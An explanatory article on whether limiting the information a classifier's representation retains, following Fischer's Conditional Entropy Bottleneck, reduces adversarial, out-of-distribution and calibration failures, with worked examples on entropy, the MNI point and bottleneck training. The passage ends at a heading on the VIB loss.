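# Can limiting the information a model retains about its training data improve robustness to adversarial, out-of-distribution and miscalibration failures?

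## The three failures and how information is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "coat" or "sandal", to a picture. Most modern ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. A network can label nearly every ordinary test picture correctly and still be unreliable in three ways. Someone can change the label by altering the picture very slightly, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. The network may also give a confident label to a picture unlike anything in its training data, which is called an out-of-distribution input. Finally, the confidence it reports with each label may not match how often its labels are right, a problem called miscalibration.

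In 2020 Ian Fischer proposed that models fail in all three ways, and memorise their training data, because they retain too much information about that data. "Information" here has a technical meaning that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and it is measured in bits. Researchers can therefore test the proposal by measuring how many bits a network's internal code retains about a picture, forcing that number down, and checking whether the failures become rarer.

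### Training and testing a classifier

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, 2017) is a convenient example dataset. It contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of fashion products in ten categories, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so a computer stores it as a list of 784 brightness values. Xiao copied this format from MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits that researchers used in many of the early robustness experiments.

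The network passes the 784 numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output of an intermediate layer is the network's internal representation of the picture, written Z. The last layer turns the representation into ten scores, and the softmax function converts these into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The network predicts the category with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

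Training starts from random weights. For each training picture, the program computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss (the gradient), moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

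With unlimited data, the average of this loss would be lowest only when the network outputs the true probability of each label, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On a finite training set, a network that already gets almost every training picture right can still lower the loss by pushing its confidence closer to 1, whether or not its accuracy on new pictures justifies that confidence.

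To test the network, the experimenter freezes its weights, runs the 10,000 held-out pictures through it and calculates the share it gets right, called the test accuracy. Test accuracy covers only unaltered pictures from the same source as the training set and doesn't measure the network's confidence, so a network can score high and still have all three failures.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The attack budget ε is the maximum size of the change, which is commonly measured with the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

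The L∞ and L2 norms can give very different sizes for the same change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of a clothing picture by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in L∞ but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in L2. Changing only one pixel by 0.5 has size 0.5 in both. So an L∞ budget permits faint changes everywhere, while an L2 budget also permits a strong change in one spot. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square. L∞ budgets that large aren't sensible, because no classifier could then identify the original picture.

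Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It reuses the machinery of training. In place of the gradient with respect to the weights, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, which tells whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Then every pixel moves by the full budget in the harmful direction, in one step:

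x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

A perturbation with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can store, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such faint changes can have a large effect because they add up across many dimensions. Suppose a unit sums 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, each shift adds only 0.01 to the sum, but together they add 7.84. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the total by about 0.28. This also explains why a network can be robust to random noise but still fail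 under an attack of equal strength.

FGSM is quick, but one step often misses the worst change within the budget. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) puts it, its designers aimed for speed and not for the best attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation on the same problem:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
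2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by a small step α in the harmful direction.
3. If the result lies outside the budget, bring it back to the nearest permitted point (the "projection"). For L∞ this just means clipping each pixel.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, recomputing the gradient each time.

The attacker can also restart from several random points and keep whichever result fools the network. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still gets right after the attack.

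Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The program runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels. Because each update changes the weights, the program must run PGD again for the next batch, so the method requires a lot of computation.

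Their CIFAR-10 experiments used small colour photographs in ten classes and allowed attacks to change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight points, and the network still got more than half the pictures wrong under the twenty-step attack.

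Those last three figures come from the same network under different attacks. A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it, so robustness is easy to overstate. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets had no robustness to PGD. A defence can also raise the measured figure by accident if it makes the gradients misleading to the attacker, which is called gradient obfuscation.

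### Out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier's training pictures come from a particular source, such as one retailer's studio photographs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and it can differ from the training pictures in two ways. In covariate shift, the picture shows a familiar category under new conditions, such as a coat in heavy rain or a pencil drawing of a coat, and one of the classifier's labels is still correct. In semantic shift, the picture shows something from no category the classifier knows, so every available label is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane.

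The system should still label the coat in the rain "coat", and staying accurate in this way is called OOD generalisation. It should flag the airplane, which is called OOD detection. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper about detectors, adopts the convention that a detector should flag only new classes and let familiar classes through even when they look different. Generalisation and detection can conflict. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 while also teaching it to be uncertain about a separate collection of outlier pictures. Detection of new classes improved on most of their benchmarks, but accuracy under covariate shift dropped by more than 10%. A report that a method "improves OOD performance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the experimenters measured.

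To measure accuracy under shift, one runs the classifier on shifted images and counts how many it gets right. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires a score for each input and a threshold. The usual baseline, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), uses the network's confidence as the score and flags inputs with low confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, it identified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

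Confidence still partly separates real digits from that noise, because the digits usually got even higher confidence. The standard measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 90% for real digits against that noise. FPR@95, another common but stricter measure, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, so lower is better. Li and colleagues tested classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found an average FPR@95 above 60% for confidence-based scores of this kind.

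They argue that a network's confidence reflects how clearly an input favors one label over the others, not how familiar the input is. A photograph of a cat and a dog together can produce low confidence even though it resembles the training data, while the airplane may get a confident answer because it happens to share whatever features separate dogs from cats.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. A classifier can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, one that guesses blindly among ten equally common categories and always reports a confidence of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only 10% of the time.

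To check calibration, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence and computes, for each bin, the average confidence and the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against confidence. Perfect calibration puts every bin on the diagonal, overconfidence puts bins below it and underconfidence puts them above. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

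ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin m) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures. The high-confidence bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The lower bin has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65, and 28 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

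Merging the two bins gives an average confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.79 over all 100 predictions, so the ECE drops to 0.04 even though the classifier has not changed. Overconfidence in one bin has partly cancelled underconfidence in the other. Very fine bins can instead inflate the ECE. If a bin holds ten predictions, each with a true 80% chance of being right, exactly eight will be right only about three times in ten. Otherwise, chance alone produces a gap. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *V-ECE* that the binned estimate is biased, depends on the choice of bins, and tends to overstate the error. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore deserve some suspicion.

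Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident, but miscalibration can also mean underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a newer network that classified 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer, which classified 81.8% correctly. The newer models were underconfident on familiar data, so any remedy that lowers confidence would make their calibration on that data worse.

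### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before seeing it. If a variable Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

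A simple example has four equally likely pictures: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. The input X is the picture, and its entropy is 2 bits because two yes-or-no questions (is it a circle? is it red?) identify it. The label Y is the shape, and its entropy is 1 bit.

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

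where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one has seen X. In the four-picture world, seeing the picture settles the shape completely, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The measure is symmetric. Start instead from the shape, and the uncertainty about the picture falls from 2 bits to 1, which is again a reduction of 1 bit. It equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent, as shape and colour are here.

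The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q, over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. People often call it a distance, but *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) cautions that it is not a metric and can be infinite, as the four pictures show. Before anyone looks, the probabilities of circle and square are ½ and ½. After someone sees the red circle, they are 1 and 0. The divergence of "after" from "before" is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The divergence of "before" from "after" is infinite because the sum contains a division by zero.

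*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes mutual information as the KL divergence between the distribution of Y with and without knowledge of X. Each of the four pictures moves the shape distribution by 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit, which agrees with the earlier calculation. The Variational Information Bottleneck (VIB) and the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB), two training methods for neural networks, penalise a KL divergence because the mutual information itself is too hard to compute.

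Now put a representation Z in the middle. The network sees only the picture, converts it into a code, and has to predict the shape from the code. Some possible codes, with all amounts in bits:

| What the code Z records | Retained about the picture, I(X;Z) | Retained about the label, I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 |
| Shape, but wrong 11% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
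| The same code for every picture | 0 | 0 |

The amount of information a code retains about the picture does not determine whether the code is useful. The shape-only and colour-only codes retain the same amount, but one contains everything the network needs and the other contains nothing it can use.

No code in the table has, or could have, more than 1 bit about the label. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) if Z depends on Y only through X. No calculation on the picture, even a randomised one, can create information about the label that the picture lacked. The same inequality gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so a code that retains half a bit about the picture has at most half a bit about the shape. Compression can discard colour without losing information about the shape, but once the colour is gone, any further compression must lose some of that information.

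### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) turned this into a general problem. Engineers already had a theory of lossy compression, but it required them to state in advance which errors matter, and nobody knows how to do that for something like speech. A recording holds the words, the speaker's voice and the noise of the room. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words, but it would be a terrible summary for someone who wants to identify the speaker.

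The paper uses a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant. If Y is the transcript, then whatever in the recording X helps to predict the words is relevant, and the rest can be discarded. If Y is the speaker's name, the same recording needs a different summary. The goal is to find a code Z that retains as little information as possible about X and as much as possible about Y. The paper expresses this as minimising I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about Y. At β = 0 that information has no weight and every input gets the same code, while a very large β favours arbitrarily detailed codes.

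Work on neural networks usually attaches β to the other term. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, for instance, write the goal as

minimise −I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z)

The trade-off is the same, but a higher β now means more compression, and from here on β always has this sense.

In the four-picture world, we can find the best code by hand. The code for shape and colour scores −1 + 2β, the code for shape alone scores −1 + β, and the constant code scores 0, where lower is better. With β = 0 the first two tie, because nothing penalises the useless bit about colour. For any β between 0 and 1, shape alone wins, so only the colour is removed. Above 1, the penalty outweighs the reward and the best code abruptly becomes the constant one, which leaves the network guessing.

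Tishby and colleagues assumed that the joint probabilities of inputs and labels are known. We know them for the four coloured shapes, but not for any collection of photographs. Their trade-off also concerns only the code that each input receives, and doesn't directly limit what the weights retain about the training set. A network might, in principle, give red and blue circles identical codes and still have weights from which someone could recover particular training pictures.

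## The hypothesis that models retain too much information

In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) attributes all three failures to models retaining too much information about their training data. He gives the same explanation for memorisation, meaning a network's ability to learn a training set with random labels. If he is right, one change to the training objective should help with all four problems, and each would not need a separate remedy.

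Fischer makes both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. In his abstract he attributes the failures to excess information without qualification, but when he turns to his evidence he writes that they are "caused in part" by it, and he repeats the "in part" in his conclusion. If excess information were the whole cause, removing it should make the failures disappear, and a well-compressed network that an attacker can still fool would refute the hypothesis. The weaker claim requires only that compression make the failures rarer. Fischer defends this version and says that he has not solved the problem. The weaker claim is easier to believe but harder to test, because almost any improvement seems to support it. So it matters how large each improvement is, and whether it came from the loss of information or from something else that changed along with the training goal.

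### Three conditions for robust generalisation

Fischer wants more from a network than ordinary test accuracy, and his term "robust generalisation" covers three conditions:

- The model keeps its ordinary accuracy on held-out data.
- It still performs well when an attacker alters the inputs, even though nobody knew during training what the attack would be.
- It detects inputs that differ strongly from the training data, whether or not an attacker made them.

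A network can easily meet one of these conditions alone. If it answers "coat" to every picture, it will never change its answer under attack, but it has no useful accuracy. Fischer argues that the methods of the time each failed at least one condition. Adversarial training usually reduces ordinary accuracy, and the network of Mądry and colleagues lost eight points on CIFAR-10. Defences with a mathematical guarantee also lower accuracy, and they cover only an attacker whom the designer specified in advance. Neither approach detects unfamiliar inputs. Attackers had already beaten some of the existing detectors, and nobody had shown that the others would withstand an unknown attack.

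Calibration is not on the list. Fischer thinks it is "not obviously a necessary condition", but he still considers it because well-calibrated confidence may help to reveal unfamiliar inputs. The list also doesn't require a network to stay accurate on familiar things in new settings, such as the coat in heavy rain.

### The minimum necessary information

We can only say that a network retains too much information if we know how much is enough. Fischer proposes a three-part criterion for the representation Z, called the minimum necessary information (MNI).

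The part he calls information specifies how to measure what a representation holds, using Shannon's entropy and mutual information rather than the number of units or weights. Necessity ties this measure to a task, here predicting the label Y from the input X. The representation Z must hold everything the input reveals about the label, so I(Y;Z) must be at least I(X;Y). Minimality requires Z to retain as little information about the input as possible while still doing the task, so I(X;Z) must be at most I(X;Y).

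One more fact turns these two limits into an exact target. The network computes Z from the picture alone, so by the data processing inequality Z can't hold more about the label than it holds about the picture. Putting the three inequalities in a row gives

I(X;Y) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The row begins and ends with the same quantity, so none of the steps can be a strict increase, and

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z)

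Fischer calls this the MNI point. A representation that misses it by retaining too much has some residual information, which is what it retains about the picture beyond what the label accounts for:

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

At the MNI point the residual information is zero. The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck, Fischer's training method, penalises an estimate of it.

For the red and blue circles and squares, where the label is the shape, the target is 1 bit for all three quantities. The code for shape and colour satisfies necessity but keeps one surplus bit, the colour. The code that gets the shape wrong 11% of the time retains about half a bit about the picture and the same half bit about the label, so its residual information is zero. But it has lost half of what the task needs, so zero residual information doesn't prove that a code is at the MNI point. Only the code for shape alone is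 at that point.

The gap can be much larger for real data. Fashion-MNIST has ten equally common categories, so the label contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If no two of the 60,000 training pictures are identical, identifying one takes log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits. A code that assigns a different value to every training picture therefore retains 12.6 bits more than the label contains.

Several codes may also satisfy the criterion equally well. Suppose the training set contains only red circles and blue squares. Colour predicts the shape perfectly, so a code for colour alone reaches the MNI point just as a code for shape does. Fischer acknowledges that the criterion does not require a unique representation. But a network that uses the colour code will misclassify a blue circle. An accidental pattern that holds throughout the training set counts as information about the label, and minimality gives no reason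 to prefer the shape code.

### When a representation can reach the point

Fischer adds that the MNI point may be unattainable, because a representation can reach it fully only if the input determines the label.

To see the difficulty, suppose that whoever labels the four pictures calls a circle "square" 11% of the time, and a square "circle" equally often. The picture now holds only half a bit about the label. To keep all of that half bit, a code has to separate circles from squares without error, because the odds of each label differ between them. Separating them takes a full bit about the picture. Necessity therefore costs 1 bit while minimality allows only half a bit, and no code can satisfy both. A blurrier code saves information about the picture but loses information about the label as well. Fischer expresses the limit as the best ratio that any code can achieve:

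η = the largest possible value of I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) ≤ 1

In this example η is (1 − 2 × 0.11)² ≈ 0.61, so a code can contain at most 0.61 bits about the label for each bit it retains about the picture.

Fischer's condition, that the input determines the label, is stricter than necessary. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, show that it is sufficient for reaching the MNI point but not required. Suppose the labeller tosses a coin to choose between "circle" and "disc" for a round picture, and between "square" and "box" for the others. Nobody can predict the exact word from the picture, but the code for shape has 1 bit about the picture and 1 bit about the word, which is all the picture reveals, so it is at the MNI point. The point can't be reached when the same label can come from pictures with different odds of receiving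 it, as with the careless labeller. Wang and colleagues note that this rules out every case in which all pairings of input and label are possible, except the trivial one where the two are unrelated. They study pairs such as cell images and drug molecules, where overlap of this kind is common. Later work in that area, *RePercENT* (2026), applies the criterion to several kinds of data at once, for cases "when the MNI point is attainable".

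Fischer regards this as a small problem for image classifiers, because an image dataset normally gives each distinct picture a single label. A powerful enough network can then get very close to the MNI point on the training set. But this applies only to the training set, which looks free of ambiguity because it is finite. A garment that half of all people would call a shirt and half a pullover still appears in it once, with one label. If the labeller made a mistake, a code at the MNI point has to record it, since the mistaken label is part of what the code must predict.

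### From surplus information to the three failures

Fischer doesn't set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it needs three premises:

1. Trained networks retain more information than the task needs.
2. The surplus includes features that are fragile, so that a tiny change to the picture alters them, or accidental, so that they stop holding outside the training set.
3. Removing the surplus removes the failures, or at least reduces them.

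Trained networks plausibly retain more information than they need, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions and has no penalty for keeping extra detail, such as the colour of a circle. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) reports a theorem by Goldfeld and others about common networks that involve no randomness and whose units have strictly increasing response functions. In these networks, the mutual information between input and representation is infinite for continuous inputs, and for discrete inputs it is a constant that training cannot change. By this measure they satisfy the hypothesis too easily, since they retain the same amount of information however they are trained, and adversarial training could make them more robust without changing that amount. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires either networks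 whose representations have some randomness or a measure of how much detail the later layers can readily use.

Fischer's theoretical support concerns ordinary accuracy. He relies on Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, who asked how far the mutual information that one measures on a training sample can be from its true value. Their analysis covers discrete inputs and labels. Roughly, a representation with few distinct codes puts many training pictures under each code, so the sample gives a good estimate of how the labels are distributed there. With thousands of codes and one or two pictures under each, the estimate is mostly luck. Fischer summarises the result as

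| true I(X;Z) − I(X;Z) measured on the training set | ≈ O( 2^I(X;Z) / √N )

where N is the number of training examples and the exponent is the value measured on the training set. One more bit in the representation doubles the top of the fraction, and √N doubles only when N quadruples. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020) accordingly describes each additional bit as requiring four times as much training data for the same generalisation.

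For Fashion-MNIST, leaving out constants, a code with 3.3 bits gives an upper limit on the error of 10 ÷ 245, or about 0.04. A code that distinguishes all 60,000 pictures gives 60,000 ÷ 245, or about 245, which is too loose to guarantee anything. The detailed code could still do well on new pictures, because a network's error can be much lower than the limit.

There are also reasons to doubt that the guarantee applies to real image classifiers. The version that depends mainly on the number of codes assumes that the code is fixed before the sample is seen. When the sample is also used to choose the code, Shamir and colleagues' simplest limit grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues cite a later analysis that found the constants too large for tasks such as image classification.

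The theorems cover new pictures from the same source as the training set, while an attacker makes pictures that would never come from that source. Fischer acknowledges this gap and treats robustness to attack as a hypothesis to "investigate empirically rather than theoretically". He also grants that the MNI criterion "does not directly apply" to detecting unfamiliar pictures, since detection depends on whether a particular model can measure how much information it retains about a particular input. His detection results on Fashion-MNIST were mixed as well. A network that retained more than the minimum was very good at detecting unfamiliar pictures, and the harm came from retaining too little information about the label. He gives no theoretical argument that retaining too much information causes miscalibration. The theory therefore bears on ordinary accuracy, which these networks already do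 well on, and the case that excess information causes the other failures rests on experiments.

### Two meanings of "information about the training data"

Fischer also cites a theoretical result from *Learners that Use Little Information* in support, calling it similar to the one by Shamir and colleagues. Both results show that a learner that uses little information does about as well on new data as on its training data. But this one measures a different quantity, the amount of information the finished model contains about its training sample.

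"Information about the training data" can mean two things. It can be I(X;Z), the information that the representation Z retains about each input X to the network, or I(W;D), the information that the trained weights W retain about the whole training set D. Fischer's wording, that models retain too much information "about the training data", literally describes information in the weights, but his criterion and the training method he builds on it limit information in the representation.

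A network's representation can retain a lot of information about each picture while its weights hold little about the training set, or the reverse. An untrained network with random weights that scrambles the pixels reversibly retains every detail of every picture in its representation, but its weights hold no information about any training set. An encoder (the part of a network that turns a picture into a code) could instead store all 60,000 Fashion-MNIST training pictures, give each the code for its correct category, and give any other picture one of the ten codes arbitrarily. Its representation would never hold more than 3.3 bits about a picture, and on the training set it would sit exactly at the MNI point, but the network would classify only about one in ten new pictures correctly.

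Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove the general version of this. Simpler features guarantee better generalisation if they were chosen without looking at the training set, although the amount of data required can still be enormous. The guarantee disappears if the network learned the features from the same training set, as deep networks do, because the encoder can overfit even when the representation is small.

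Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, found a way to restore a guarantee by counting both quantities. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their limit on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data is

√( [ I(X;Z|Y) + I(W;D) ] / N )

where W now means the weights of the encoder. This is good news for Fischer in one respect, because the first term is exactly the residual information, which is zero at the MNI point. The limit also grows only with the square root of the residual information, where the older formula grew exponentially with I(X;Z). If the encoder comes from a different dataset, the term for the weights drops out and low residual information is enough. When the network learns its encoder from the training set, however, both terms have to be small, and the MNI criterion constrains only one of them. Kawaguchi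 and colleagues add that controlling this information is one way to control the gap and not a necessary one, so a network that retains a surplus may still generalise well.

The two quantities may be linked in practice, since an encoder that must discard most details of each picture may have less opportunity to memorise. Fischer's test with random labels suggests some link. But the definitions don't imply one, so it would have to come from the way networks learn, and an experiment that limits I(X;Z) is only indirect evidence about what the weights retain.

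### Fragile features that predict the label

Fragile features may not belong to the surplus, as the hypothesis assumes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable largely because they use patterns that do predict the label. Fischer published later and refers to their work, so he was aware of this problem.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

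average over (x, y) of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this stays true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

average over (x, y) of [ the minimum over permitted changes δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The shape of an ear might be robust, while a faint texture that no person would notice might be useful but non-robust.

To show that such features exist in ordinary data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 picture and changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They labelled each altered picture with its target class, trained a new network on these pictures, and tested it on ordinary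 pictures with correct labels.

When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The visible content of its training pictures was almost useless for predicting their labels. A small part of the 63.3% may come from robust features that leaked through, as Gabriel Goh later found. In a harder version, the target depended on the original class, so all the altered dogs might be labelled "cat", and a network that learned from the visible dogs would misclassify real ones. Accuracy was still 43.7%. These figures are hard to explain unless the tiny changes contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

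This creates a problem for Fischer's MNI criterion. Suppose the outline of a garment identifies its category in nine out of ten pictures, and a faint pattern of pixels identifies it in the rest. The pattern is then part of I(X;Y), and a representation without it violates necessity, so the criterion would require the network to keep a feature that an attacker can exploit. If the outline and the pattern give the same information, minimality favours dropping one of them but doesn't specify which.

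Fischer replies that compression works by degree, because at the MNI point the representation must have "scaled" the features according to their importance for predicting the label. A fragile feature that predicts little will have little influence, so an attacker has to change it much more to flip the answer, and may reach the limit on allowed changes first.

This reply is plausible for weak features, but the equations don't establish it. Mutual information stays the same if a network doubles every number in its representation, so the MNI point alone doesn't determine how strongly the network responds to any feature. A training method that adds noise to the representation may produce the scaling that Fischer describes, but the scaling would then come from the method rather than the criterion. The reply is also weakest when fragile features are important for predicting the label, because scaling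 by importance would leave them with a lot of influence. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that, taken together, fragile features are quite important. One can even construct data for which the minimal code keeps only the fragile feature.

A model's fragility depends on which changes to a picture count as small. Ilyas and colleagues call this a human-selected notion of similarity, and neither the pictures nor the labels contain it. Adversarial training supplies it through the permitted changes δ. The MNI criterion uses only X and Y, so it cannot distinguish an ear from a texture that predicts the label equally well.

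Another of their experiments supports Fischer's hypothesis better. They built a second training set in which each picture kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness, and they remark that the new set contains less information about the original one. So removing the right information can make a network more robust, but they used an already robust network to decide what to remove.

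Rohin Shah raised a related doubt when he summarised Fischer's paper for the Alignment Newsletter. Citing Ilyas and colleagues, he was "not sure to what extent models learn truly irrelevant information". If most of what a network uses helps to predict the label, compression can remove little before it starts to reduce accuracy. Shah still thought it sensible to discourage a network from learning what it won't need, and he read the experimental results as a sign of some benefit.

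Some adversarial examples do seem to exploit something irrelevant. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes of vulnerability, and mention adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network can't learn to classify real pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. A network fooled by them is reacting to something that carries no information about the label, which is closer to the surplus Fischer had in mind. But he defines the minimum on ordinary pictures, and a network can retain little surplus information about those while still reacting badly to a change that never occurs among them.

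## How bottleneck training works

Testing Fischer's hypothesis requires lowering the amount of information in a network's representation while changing as little else as possible. VIB and CEB do this by approximating the information bottleneck objective, −I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z), and minimising the approximation by gradient descent. They replace both mutual information terms with computable quantities because the exact objective is intractable for a deep network. These replacements complicate the test, since a network trained with them may improve for reasons that have little to do with how much information its representation contains.

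### Why the exact bottleneck is out of reach

The encoder gives each picture x a distribution of codes, p(z|x), and p(z) is the distribution of codes over all pictures. Computing I(X;Z) requires both. For Fashion-MNIST, p(z) would be an average of 60,000 distributions, one for each training picture, and every update to the weights would change all of them. I(Z;Y) is no easier to compute, since it requires the true probability of each label given a code.

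According to *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), the exact calculation works when the inputs, codes and labels are all discrete, or when they jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The original algorithm of Tishby and colleagues handles the discrete case by filling in a table with an entry for each input. This is feasible for clustering words, but it provides no code for a photograph outside the table.

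Another problem is that an ordinary network, which adds no noise, can have infinite mutual information with a continuous input. Suppose a network reads a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs the code z = x/2. Doubling z recovers x to any number of binary digits, and each digit carries one bit of information. Squeezing the codes into a narrower range doesn't help, because x can still be recovered exactly.

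*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves this for almost every choice of weights in deep networks with common activation functions such as the sigmoid. The bottleneck objective is then infinite too, so training can't lower it.

Stored pictures are discrete, so I(X;Z), the information a code Z carries about its picture X, is finite. It stays at 15.9 bits as long as every Fashion-MNIST training picture has a different code. A small change to the weights normally keeps the codes distinct, so the gradient of I(X;Z) is zero almost everywhere and training cannot use it to reduce the information.

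Adding noise to the code solves both problems, because codes that lie close together become hard to tell apart. For instance, if the noiseless codes are Gaussian with variance 3 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the noisy code retains ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit about the input. But the network could raise this to 4.1 bits by multiplying its output by 10 before the noise is added, which makes the noise small relative to the codes. The noise therefore makes the information finite, but a penalty is still needed to keep it small.

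### The VIB loss

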